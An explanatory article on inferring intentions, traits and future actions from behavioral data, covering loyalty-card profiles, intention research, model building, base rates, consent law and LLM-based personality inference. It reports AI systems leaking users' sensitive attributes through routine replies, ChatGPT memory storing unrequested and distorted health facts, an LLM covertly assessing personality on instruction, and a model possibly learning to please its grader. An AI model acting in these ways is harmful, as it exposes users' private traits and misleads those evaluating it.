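# Predicting Intent from Behavioral Data and the Meaning of Consent

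## What does it mean to infer an intention from behavioral data?

Predicting intent from behavioral data means using records of what people have done, such as purchases, clicks, movements and messages, to estimate what they want or will do next. Organizations keep some of these records on purpose and accumulate others as a by-product of running a service. Retailers use such predictions to decide who gets a discount, websites use them to guess which visitors will buy, and some police forces have used them to guess where crimes will happen or who will commit them. The estimates usually come from machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in many people's records and applies them to someone new.

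Privacy law in much of the world relies on consent. An organization explains what it will do with a person's data, and the person agrees or refuses. This arrangement developed when most records held facts that people had supplied or clerks had written down. A prediction is a new statement about a person, who did not make it and may never see it. Whether consent to the record also covers the prediction depends partly on what a program computes when its makers say it infers an intention.

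### Provided, observed and inferred data

A grocery loyalty card generates three kinds of data. Shoppers who join the free program of Kroger, a large US supermarket chain, give the company provided data, which are their name, home address, email address and phone number, in exchange for discounts. When they use the card, Kroger can record their purchases, which are observed data. More than 95% of Kroger's transactions are tied to a card. From these records, and sometimes from demographic or online data, the company infers things that shoppers never stated, such as their income or a taste for cruises. These conclusions are inferred data.

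Consumer Reports' *Inside Kroger's Secret Shopper Profiles* describes the file on one customer, Hazem Salem of Oregon, who obtained his 62-page profile under a new state privacy law. The profile listed Salem as a woman in a household of two, with a high school degree and an income of about $66,000, who was very likely to want a cruise. He is actually a man in a family of three, an electrical engineer with a college degree and a six-figure income, and he does not want a cruise. Kroger correctly classed him as a disloyal customer, since he shops there occasionally for items such as a particular oat milk and buys most of his food at a cheaper store. One file can't establish the whole system's error rate, but it shows how a company can have a good purchase history and still draw bad conclusions from it, because the purchases may be a poor sample of the person's life.

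The Article 29 Working Party, an EU advisory body on data protection, drew the same lines in its *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016). It classed a mailing address and a user name as provided data; search history, location and the heartbeat recorded by a wearable device as observed; and a credit score or an assessment of a user's health as inferred. The category depends on how the organization obtained the item. *Tell me something new* (Custers and Vrabec, 2024) points out that an age typed into a form is provided, but the same age calculated from a date of birth is inferred. Some facts can only be inferred. People cannot report their own statistical life expectancy, for example, because calculating it requires other people's records.

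People also know less about each successive kind. The OECD's *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data* reproduces a classification by the privacy specialist Martin Abrams, which rates individuals' awareness as high for provided data, medium to low for observed data and low for inferred data. The boundaries between these kinds are not always clear. Abrams puts credit card purchases under provided data and loyalty cards under observed data, though one shopping trip can produce both.

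### Intentions, traits and acts

Kroger's file gave Salem a "cruise likelihood" of 6 out of 7. The number could mean that he enjoys cruises, that he plans to book one, or that he will book one. The first is a trait, a lasting characteristic such as a taste, a political leaning or extraversion. The second is an intention. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, define intentions as "self-instructions" to reach an outcome or perform an action, and include how committed the person is. The third is an act. People who love cruises may have no plan to take one, people with a plan may drop it, and others book on impulse.

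Psychologists have measured how closely people's behavior matches their intentions, mostly by asking people what they intend and checking later what they did. They usually report the result as a correlation (r), which measures the linear relation between two quantities on a scale from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning none. Squaring it gives the share of variance explained, here the share of the differences in people's behavior that is associated with differences in their intentions. In 2002, the psychologist Paschal Sheeran pooled ten earlier reviews covering 422 studies and found an average correlation of .53. Prestwich et al. (2015) give the corresponding share of variance as 28%, across 82,107 participants. By the usual rule of thumb in psychology, .10 is a small correlation, .30 medium and .50 large, so this is a large effect, though it leaves 72% of the variance unexplained.

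In a newer and larger summary, *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, Conner and Norman (2025) report a lower average correlation between intention and behavior, .42 over 465 studies, or about 18% of the variance. In the studies that also accounted for past behavior, the correlation fell to .22, or about 5% of the variance that past behavior leaves unexplained. Behavioral data record past behavior, so an organization with a good history of what someone has done would gain only modestly, on average, from also knowing what that person says he or she intends.

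Sheeran sorted people by whether they intended to act and whether they then did, and found that most of the mismatch between intention and behavior came from people who meant to act and did not, whom he called "inclined abstainers". In a review of this research on health behaviors, the National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, reports that a median of 93% of people with no intention of doing the healthy thing did not do it, while about half of those who intended to do it never did. A stated "no" therefore predicted behavior much better than a stated "yes". The mismatch is reversed for disapproved behavior. Most adolescents say they have no intention of taking risks with their health, but many do so when the chance arises. Some researchers therefore measure willingness, meaning what a person would do in a given situation, separately from intention.

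People often fail to act on their intentions for ordinary reasons. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb cite, 8% of healthy young participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when something else divided their attention. Other people miss the opportunity or have second thoughts. People are most likely to act on intentions that stay stable over time. Intentions also tend to predict action less well when more than a few months separate the two.

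Habit matters most when inferring intentions from records. According to Sheeran and Webb, most behavior is habitual or follows automatically from cues in the situation, and intentions predict habitual behavior less well than other behavior. A program can easily predict that a shopper who buys the same milk every Tuesday will buy it again, without inferring anything about the shopper's thoughts. It can therefore predict an act correctly without having detected an intention, and it could in principle correctly identify an intention that the person never carries out.

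### How a predictive model is built

A predictive model is a program that learns from many people's records which patterns go with an outcome, then uses those patterns to score new people. Agrawal, Habeeb and Hsueh (2017), in *Learning User Intent from Action Sequences on Interactive Systems*, built one for a website where people buy and sell tickets. Techniques have changed since then, but the stages of building their model are typical and easy to follow.

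They began with the clicks from a large number of visits, sampled over three months in late 2016 and put in chronological order. Each click came with details such as the type of page it was on or how long it followed the one before. They then labeled each visit by whether it included a purchase, and the model has to learn to reproduce this label.

The third step was training. Agrawal and colleagues used a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, that reads a sequence in order. It condenses the clicks into a list of numbers y and turns that list into a score z = σ(Wy + b), where W and b are among the adjustable numbers and σ squeezes any value into the range between 0 and 1. Training then assigns a penalty based on how far the score is from the label. If the visit ended in a purchase, the penalty is -ln(z), which is about 0.1 for a score of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a score of 0.1.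 If there was no purchase, the penalty is -ln(1 - z). The computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the average penalty, and their final values are the learned pattern.

The finished model gives each new visit a score, which its users interpret as the probability of a purchase. This probability mainly describes a group, not an individual. Custers and Vrabec give the example of a profile in which 55% of teenagers are gamers. Applied to a teenager named John, the profile gives him a 55% probability of being a gamer, although he either is one or is not. Somebody must also choose the threshold score above which the organization acts. A lower threshold catches more of the true cases but raises more false alarms. The choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and a wrongful police visit is much more serious than a wasted coupon.

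The choice of label matters most, because the label is all that the model learns to predict. Agrawal and colleagues write a visitor's actions as a function of intent and habitual behavior, and they acknowledge that intent is unknown and difficult to read directly from the actions. They train the model to predict purchases instead. Later they group the visits that the model got wrong into clusters and assume that each cluster represents a similar intent. They could not check that assumption, because the data contained no statements from visitors about what they had come to do.

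The same substitution appears in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Online Shoppers Purchasing Intention Dataset* (2018), a public dataset for building and comparing models. It covers 12,330 visits to a shopping site, each by a different user, and records details such as the number of product pages viewed, the time spent on them and how close the visit was to a holiday like Mother's Day. Despite the name, the outcome it records is whether the visit ended in a purchase. Someone who bought on a whim therefore counts as a positive case, and someone who had decided to buy but whose card failed counts as a negative one.

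With shopping, the purchase is at least the event the seller cares about. The substitution does more damage when the label is a poor measure of the event too. A model meant to predict crime commonly learns from arrests, since nobody has a full record of crimes and who committed them. An arrest requires that police learn of an offense, find a suspect and decide to act. Offenders the police never catch appear in the data as people who did nothing, and innocent people the police arrest appear as offenders. If officers patrol one neighborhood more heavily than another, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct, and a model that accurately predicts arrests will score them as more dangerous.

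The input data can have a similar problem, because one organization often uses another's inferences as data. Custers and Vrabec describe an insurer that sets premiums using both income and a credit score. If the credit score already reflects income, then income counts twice, which amplifies any pattern in it.

### Base rates and false alarms

How much a flag means also depends on the base rate, or how common the outcome is in the whole population. Suppose 100 people in a population of 100,000 will commit a violent act. A test correctly flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, which would be respectable accuracy for a test of this kind.

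| | Will commit the act | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 4,995 | 5,075 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 94,905 | 94,925 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,075 people flagged, 80 (about 1.6%) are true cases, and the rest are false alarms. This share of true cases is called the positive predictive value. The test is still correct for about 95% of all people tested, but a test that flagged nobody would be correct for 99.9%. Overall accuracy is therefore not very informative when the outcome is rare.

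The same test does much better on a common outcome. In the UCI data, 1,908 of the 12,330 visits ended in a purchase, a base rate of about 15.5%. If the test caught 80% of these visits and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, its positive predictive value would be roughly 75%. For the rare violent act, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.08% for half of the flags to be right.

In the first example, a flagged person is about 16 times as likely as the average member of the population to commit the act. This higher risk might justify offering help to all 5,075 flagged people, but it is a very weak basis for detaining any one of them.

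### Notice and consent

The legal idea that people should have a say over records about them goes back to the early 1970s, when governments and large companies were moving their files onto computers. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, chaired by Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. The committee concluded that computers were shifting power toward organizations, whose files increasingly influenced people's lives while the people described in them had comparatively little control over them. It saw nothing inherently unfair in trading some privacy for a benefit, provided that both sides helped set the terms.

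The committee proposed five principles of fair information practice. No system of personal records should be secret. People should be able to find out what a record about them contains and how an organization uses it, to stop information collected for one purpose from being used for another without their consent, and to correct mistakes. Organizations should make sure the data are reliable enough for their intended use and guard against misuse. *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* counts the committee's work among the more significant influences on that US law and on other federal, state and local privacy legislation. The openness and consent requirements became the core of what lawyers call the notice-and-consent model, in which an organization tells people what it will do with their data and they decide whether to allow it. Custers and Vrabec note that people rarely read the notices.

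Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, consent is one of six grounds on which an organization may process personal data. Consent and the need to carry out a contract are among the most common. Valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It requires a statement or a clear action, so silence or a box ticked in advance does not count. The organization must be able to prove that it obtained consent, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. Consent must be explicit when it is the basis for processing special category data, such as data on health, religion or sexuality. The Article 29 Working Party considered that an employee's consent to an employer will often not be freely given, because of the imbalance of power between them.

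## How well can traits be inferred from what people do and write?

Hazem Salem could easily tell that Kroger's file had his income and family size wrong, but a trait such as extraversion has no official record to check against. Researchers usually ask people to fill in a questionnaire and measure how closely a program's scores correlate with their answers. Most use the Big Five, a model that describes personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People may flatter or misjudge themselves, so a high correlation shows only that the program's scores match how people describe themselves.

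### From Facebook likes to language models

In the best-known early study, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) trained models on the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers. In pairs of one gay and one straight man, their model scored the gay man as more likely to be gay 88% of the time. The equivalent figures were 85% for telling Democrats from Republicans and 60% for telling whether someone's parents had separated before the person turned 21. Fewer than 5% of the users labeled gay had liked explicitly gay groups, so most of the signal came from likes that don't openly indicate sexuality. Sorting pairs is easier than finding members of a small minority in a whole population.

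Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), compared a model based on Facebook likes with the judgments of people's Facebook friends. The model's scores correlated .56 with people's self-ratings, compared with .49 for friends who answered ten questions about them. Stachl and colleagues, in *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (2020), logged the calls, music, app use and movements of 624 volunteers for 30 days and predicted personality about as well as earlier researchers had from social media.

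All of these models needed training on hundreds or thousands of people whose traits the researchers already knew. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on huge amounts of text, can guess traits without that step. Staab and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave LLMs the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Human readers had supplied the correct answers, labeling only what they could work out from the comments. The result therefore shows that an LLM can match a careful reader at much lower cost, but it is weaker evidence about attributes that no reader could find.

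### Two conflicting results on personality

Texts often contain explicit clues to the writer's location and income, but rarely to their personality. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, tested seven commercial LLMs on two samples, one of spontaneous streams of thought and one of daily video diaries. "Zero-shot" means that the models got instructions but no training examples for the task. Their scores agreed with people's self-ratings at least as well as established benchmarks do, including ratings by other people. Averaging the scores of all the models worked best. The scores also predicted daily behavior and mental health outcomes.

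In *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, a press release about the study, the University of Michigan suggested that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. It also acknowledged that the researchers, who studied a little over 160 people, had not tested the AI against friends or family. The comparison with friends therefore relies on typical figures from other research.

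Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, got much weaker results. They tested models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on interviews with 555 US adults, 518 of whom had completed a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. The highest correlation between the models' scores and the questionnaire scores was .25, for conscientiousness, and some correlations were negative. OpenAI's model gave nearly the same scores when run again on the same interviews, so random variation in its output did not cause the weak results. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, added the newer GPT-5 mini and reached the same conclusion.

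*Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) gives Wright's result for the streams of thought as a correlation of .415, or about 17% of the variance in self-ratings, compared with about 6% for the best result on the interviews.

### Why the results differ

One likely reason is the kind of text. Interviewers asked firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, injured adults, college students and others about the previous day and about events such as a frightening incident, and their answers may reveal a passing state more than a lasting trait. Zhu and colleagues describe a participant who had just had a week full of recruitment events and group activities. A model rated this person 4.5 out of 5 for extraversion, but the participant's own rating was 2.

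In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) tested whether a chatbot's instructions affect how accurately personality can be inferred from its conversations. They randomly assigned 566 people to chat with versions of GPT-4 that differed only in their instructions, then had the same model score each transcript. The scores' average correlation with users' self-ratings was .443 when the chatbot was told to assess personality covertly, .218 when it was told to get to know the user, and .117 when it was told to be a helpful assistant. Users found the covert assessment as natural and pleasant as the conversation meant to get to know them.

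*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in writing tasks. Questions aimed at a specific trait produced more accurate scores than generic ones because the answers contained more relevant material. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) also fits this pattern. Its 33 participants each had 20 short guided chats with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the correlations ranged from .38 to .58. These figures are imprecise because the sample is so small. For a correlation of .46, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .14 to .69.

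Wigler and colleagues generated detailed personality descriptions from the questionnaire scores of 290 real people and had LLMs write life stories in character as the people described. Other LLMs then estimated the original scores from the stories, with an average correlation of .75. People don't write to match a personality profile, so this result is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary text. It does suggest that LLMs can recognize traits when a text expresses them strongly, and that ordinary text often expresses them less strongly.

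The choice of model seems to matter less than the material it is given. Peters and colleagues got a correlation of .443 with a version of GPT-4 from 2023. *From direct scoring to cue integration* (Yang and Li, 2026) used the much newer GPT-5.4 and averaged only .198. Its 374 participants, who were at workplace training sessions, looked at a picture and said aloud which character was most like them at work, with family and with friends, and which they liked most and least. The correlation was .461 for extraversion but only .091 for conscientiousness. People show how outgoing they are when they talk about their place in a social scene, but few describe themselves as careless at a work event.

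Yang and Li also found that GPT-5.4 avoided harsh scores. On a nine-point scale, the 38 least agreeable participants rated themselves 2.4 on average, while the model gave them 6.8. Correlation can fail to reveal this error because scores that are far too high can still put people in roughly the right order. An employer using such scores to screen for disagreeable applicants would find almost none.

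Averaging over several models can explain only a small part of the gap, because it cancels errors that differ from model to model but leaves the errors they share. On the interviews, different models' ratings correlated with one another at between .54 and .76, depending on the trait, and much less with people's self-ratings. If seven models each correlated .20 with self-ratings and .65 with one another, their average would correlate about .24 with self-ratings, still well below .415.

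The questionnaire could also have lowered the correlations. Zhu and colleagues measured five traits with only two questions each, and short scales are noisy. The highest correlation one can expect to observe is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, which ranges from 0 to 1. Reliability in this sample was between .43 and .69, so a true correlation of .415 would have appeared as roughly .27 to .35. This could explain much of the shortfall for some traits, but not the correlations near or below zero. Yang and Li's 60-item questionnaire was much more reliable, at .82 or above for every trait, and their average correlation was still low.

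Zhu and colleagues may also have damaged their data in the second paper by removing common English words from the transcripts before analysis. Standard lists of such words include "I" and "not", so "I am not relaxed" could become "relaxed". But in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) later gave GPT-5 mini the same interviews in conversational form, with the interviewers' questions included, and the scores did not improve.

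In the same paper, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, which means they trained the existing model further on examples of the task. They used about 80% of the interviews together with the participants' own scores, then tested the model on the remaining 20%, roughly 104 people. They did this twice with the same settings.

| Trait | GPT-5 mini, instructions only (r) | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned, two runs (r) |
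|---|---|---|
| Openness | -.034 | -.085 and -.138 |
| Conscientiousness | .158 | .686 and .718 |
| Extraversion | -.092 | .389 and .172 |
| Agreeableness | .067 | .626 and .631 |
| Neuroticism | -.026 | .422 and .403 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved predictions of conscientiousness and agreeableness but did not improve predictions of openness. There are reasons to doubt the highest correlations. Given the noise in a two-question scale, a correlation of .718 implies a true correlation of about .86 between the model's scores and people's underlying self-image, far above the .49 that Facebook friends achieved. The sample pooled five groups, so if firefighters rated themselves as more conscientious than students did, for example, the model could do well just by recognizing firefighters. The researchers also used a single split of the data, which makes the result sensitive to who happened to be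 in the test group.

Other studies found smaller gains. In the results Wigler and colleagues collected from real people's text, fine-tuned models correlated .37 with self-ratings on job interview answers, about .40 on life stories and .53 on open-ended responses. Chawota and colleagues also found fine-tuned models the most accurate and zero-shot scoring the least accurate. A company that has both questionnaire answers and text from some users can therefore probably infer other users' personalities better than someone who pastes a message into a chatbot. It seems reasonable to expect a correlation of .4 to .5 for suitable text and .1 to .2 for ordinary requests to an assistant.

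### Inferences from chatbot logs

The low figure for ordinary requests comes from 15 messages per person, and real users send far more. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. An LLM classified 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. The researchers then removed the messages in which users openly stated things like their age, gender or religion, and used Llama 3.3, which anyone can download, to infer each person's age bracket, gender and country from the rest.

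Accuracy here is weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's guesses that were right with the share of true cases it found. The model scored .86 for country, .76 for gender and .51 for age. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored .26, .52 and .23. The first 5% of a user's history was typically enough to predict country and gender. Some of the accuracy on country is unsurprising, since Brazilians mostly write in Portuguese, but the model also correctly placed 95% of the Indian users.

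The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. In the reasons it generated for its answers, it treated technical questions as evidence that a user was male, technical skill as evidence that they were Western, and fluent English as evidence that they were American. It correctly identified only half of the women, about half of the Pakistanis and none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. Removing explicit statements therefore did little to protect people who fit the stereotypes, while the model inferred false profiles for others.

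For 212 of the Indian participants, Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube records, so they could compare sources for the same people. ChatGPT logs were the best source for age, education and voting preference. Google searches were best for gender and income, and YouTube searches for religion. Voting preference was the hardest to infer, with a best score of .52. The gender score was .90, but 82% of this group were men, so always guessing "man" would have scored about .74.

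Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined health information in the same donated histories. An LLM classified 21.31% of 179,057 conversations as containing personal health data. The researchers also studied ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about a user for later conversations. Over 95% of the stored entries did not follow a user's request to remember something, though the researchers detected requests by searching for phrases like "remember this" and may have missed unusual wordings. Memory entries also tended to record temporary symptoms as permanent diagnostic traits. This resembles the mistake in the interview study, where a busy week was taken as a sign of an outgoing personality, but a mistake stored in memory can affect every later conversation.

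Traits can now also be inferred from what AI assistants write to other people on a user's behalf. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models current in late 2026. The researchers invented ten users and gave the assistant memories pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. The assistant then answered a routine message, for example about a hotel booking, and a separate LLM tried to guess the attribute from only that message and the reply. The researchers counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without using the sensitive information.

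With instructions to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases. But the second LLM had it among its top three guesses in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases respectively, after the researchers subtracted how often it guessed right with no sensitive memories present. A typical giveaway was a request for a hotel refrigerator to store medication. Each case counted as a leak if any of five sampled replies revealed the attribute, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. The users were fictional, and the researchers had chosen attributes that affect everyday needs such as food and sleep. The experiment shows what a reader can infer from these replies, but it doesn't show how often this happens to real users.

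### How accurate are the profiles that data brokers sell?

Most academic studies use volunteers who have disclosed the traits being inferred. Data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people, usually have no such disclosures for most of the people they profile. They sell "segments", lists of people who supposedly share an attribute, such as men aged 25 to 54 or people interested in sports. Advertisers can rarely check who is on these lists.

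Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?* (2019), checked more than 90 audience segments from 19 data brokers in three field tests. The profiles raised the share of people with the targeted attribute by between 0% and 77% on average, compared with picking people at random. Software that optimized who saw the ads improved the results further. The researchers concluded that the segments often cost more than they were worth, except when the advertising space was expensive.

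In a later study, *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (2024), Neumann, Tucker and others used five field tests and 15 brokers to find out whose profiles were wrong. People with higher incomes were more likely to have a profile, and more likely to have an accurate one. The researchers linked this to how much time people spend online and how many devices they own. Differences between brokers explained almost none of the variation in accuracy, so switching to a better broker would not help much. The main problem is how much data a person leaves behind. Poorer people may escape some advertising as a result, but they are also more exposed to mistakes when someone uses such a profile to make a decision about them.

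### Why a weak correlation can still pay

Companies buy and build such profiles anyway because small gains in accuracy add up over many people. Suppose a seller wants to reach the more extraverted half of 10 million people and has scores that correlate .2 with extraversion. If both the scores and extraversion are normally distributed, the share of people with above-average scores who belong to the more extraverted half is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, or about 56% for r = .2, compared with 50% for people picked at random. The score is therefore a poor guide to any one person, but if the seller contacts the 5 million people with the highest scores, it will reach about 320,000 more extraverts than if it had picked 5 million at random.

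Suppose that 2% of the extraverts who see an ad buy the product, compared with 1% of everyone else. Each ad costs 15 cents to show, and each sale brings in $10 before advertising costs. Ads shown at random lead to a sale 1.5% of the time and break even. Ads shown to the high scorers lead to a sale about 1.56% of the time, which yields a profit of roughly $32,000 over 5 million ads. With a correlation of .4, the profit would about double. The scores misclassify 44% of recipients, but showing an ad to one of them costs the same 15 cents as showing it to anyone else.

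The margin is only about two-thirds of a cent per ad. If a broker charged one cent per person for the scores, the seller would lose money, a problem Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield found with many real segments. A platform that already holds its users' likes, searches or chats can compute the scores itself at little extra cost, so it can profit from inferences too weak to be worth buying.

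## How well can a person's next choices and life events be predicted?

Weak inferences can be profitable in advertising because each mistake costs little. Other predictions have to be right about particular people. An assistant that prepares the wrong task wastes its user's time, and a hospital that watches the wrong patients may miss the ones in danger. These predictions are also about what people will do, which depends only partly on their traits. Researchers have tested them over periods from two minutes to six years.

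### From screenshots to statements about a person

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that builds a "general user model", a list of statements about a person, from screenshots it takes while that person works. Each statement has a confidence score between 0 and 1. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, for example, the program might record with confidence 1.0 that the user is invited to a friend's wedding, and with confidence 0.4 that the user needs to buy or rent a suit.

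When the user types or clicks, the program captures the screen, and a vision-language model (an AI that handles both images and text) describes it in words. A filter is meant to block anything the user would not want recorded, such as a banking password. An LLM then explains what the user seems to be doing, derives a statement from that explanation, and rates its confidence in the statement and how quickly it will go out of date. The program then searches its list for related statements and has the LLM revise them. In one example from the researchers, the list included a statement that the user sometimes looked at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6 out of 10. After the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the LLM changed this to "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raised the confidence to 10.

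The researchers tested the program on the last 200 emails of each of 18 people, most of them recruited at a university. Each participant judged whether a sample of the program's statements was true. This is a better check than Agrawal and colleagues had for their ticket website, because the participants knew their own plans. They rated 76% of the statements as true, including all of those with the program's highest confidence score. In a second test, five people let the program record their screens for five days and rated 79% of its statements as true.

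These figures are less impressive than they look, since some statements would be true of almost anyone, such as that the user values privacy. A simpler version of the program, which never looked up or revised earlier statements, was right 74% of the time on the emails. The full version's advantage was supposed to be its confidence scores. The researchers measured these with the Brier score, the average of (p - y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. The full version scored 0.17 on the emails, compared with about 0.18 for giving every statement a confidence of 0.76. On the screen recordings it scored 0.28, worse than the 0.25 for giving every statement a confidence of 0.5. Most of the error came from low confidence in true statements, which is the safer kind of mistake for an assistant that acts on them.

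The program also treated things a person had merely received as signs of what they wanted. It based some statements about one participant's interests on a phishing email, with fairly high confidence. Some correct statements made people uncomfortable, such as one that a participant was unhappy with their job. Participants in the email test flagged 7 of 180 statements as privacy violations. One participant in the screen test said they would never have installed the program without knowing and trusting the researcher.

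### Predicting the next two minutes

A statement such as "needs to rent a suit" describes a need or plan that the user may never act on. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, tried to predict the actions themselves. They used screenshots that an earlier project had collected from the phones of consenting adults, selecting 20 people who used their phones for at least an hour every day over four weeks in 2021. A vision-language model turned the 1.9 million screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering around 15 seconds.

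The researchers' model, LongNAP, reads a user's last 16 actions and predicts the next eight, which span roughly two minutes. Suppose a scientist has just opened an email with critical reviews of a paper. LongNAP first writes a short note about what the scientist may do next and uses it to search its earlier notes about them. The search might return notes that the scientist puts off writing and likes to divide work among coauthors on the messaging service Slack. LongNAP then revises its note to take these into account and predicts specific actions, such as checking experiment results and messaging the coauthors.

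The user's actions over the next two minutes serve as the correct answers, so nobody has to label the data. During training, another AI model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, scored LongNAP's predictions from 0 to 1 for similarity to the real actions, and the training made high-scoring predictions more likely. The researchers trained a separate version for each user on two weeks of data, used the third week to monitor progress, and tested it on the fourth.

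LongNAP's average similarity score was 0.38, compared with 0.27 for Gemini 3.0 Flash, which was given examples from the user's past but not trained on that user. The researchers counted a prediction as well aligned if it scored at least 0.5, roughly the score for getting the main activity right but missing some details or the order. Of LongNAP's predictions, 17.1% were well aligned. The researchers also had LongNAP make 20 predictions for each case and treated agreement among them as a sign of confidence. In the most confident tenth of cases, 25.9% were well aligned.

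The percentages are low partly because the question is so open. A phone user could do thousands of things next, and LongNAP has to name the right ones without a list of options. A narrower question, such as whether someone will open a shopping app this evening, could be much easier. The researchers also ran out of budget before the models stopped improving, so longer training would probably raise the scores. However, the same AI model graded both the training and the test, so LongNAP may have partly learned to make predictions that this grader scores highly. Two of the researchers themselves compared the predictions with the real actions, and they preferred LongNAP's to those of other methods 79% of the time.

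Some people were much easier to predict than others. One user, who did almost nothing on the phone except fill in online surveys, had an average score of 0.46, while the least predictable user had 0.30. This fits the finding that habits are easy to predict without knowing what a person intends. Predictions were also much better when a model was trained on the person's own history. When Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate model on each of five people, the average score was 0.38, compared with about 0.26 when they trained one model on ten other people and tested it on those five.

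### Simulating a person's answers

Many companies want to predict how people will respond to something with no history, such as a new product or job offer. Some use digital twins, which are LLMs that are given a lot of information about a real person and then answer questions as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) tested twins based on people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, economic preferences, reasoning and background, which took almost two and a half hours on average. The researchers invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a news article or apply for a job, and asked the twins the same questions.

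They measured accuracy by dividing the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's by the length of the scale, then subtracting the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 - 1/6, or about 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's for each question, then averaged the correlations.

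| What the LLM received | Average accuracy | Average correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No LLM, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers score 0.629 because the measure gives partial credit for being close. The hundreds of extra answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics alone, which is not statistically significant, but they improved the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins based on all the answers might answer 3 and 5. Both sets of twins are one point off for each person, but only the second set puts the two people in the right order.

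The twins also resembled one another too much. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to those of an LLM that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. They were also too well informed, and did better than people on questions with objectively correct answers. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not fix this. The best correlation, 0.232, came from the older GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Like data brokers' profiles, the twins were more accurate for people with more education and income.

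An earlier study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, 2024), got much better results by simulating more than 1,000 people in the US based on two-hour spoken interviews with an AI interviewer. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), these simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US attitudes, with 85% accuracy, compared with about 70% for simulations that used only demographics.

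The 85% is a ratio, and the share of answers that matched was lower. People don't always give the same answers twice, so the participants took the same survey again two weeks later, and the researchers divided the simulations' accuracy by the participants' consistency with themselves. In an earlier test of the twins that Peng and colleagues used, this adjustment raised the accuracy from 72% to 88%. Those twins therefore looked as good as the interview-based ones until Peng and colleagues gave them new questions.

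The two studies also calculated correlations differently. The interview study compared each person's answers with their simulation's across many questions. A simulation of a typical American would do fairly well on this measure, even with no information about the individual, because nearly everyone agrees with some statements and disagrees with others. Peng and colleagues compared answers across people, one question at a time, which measures how well the twins capture differences between people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports both measures for the same twins, using several more recent models. On classic reasoning problems, the correlations within a person were medium to large, but the correlations across people were mostly below 0.30 and, for about half of the tasks, no better than chance.

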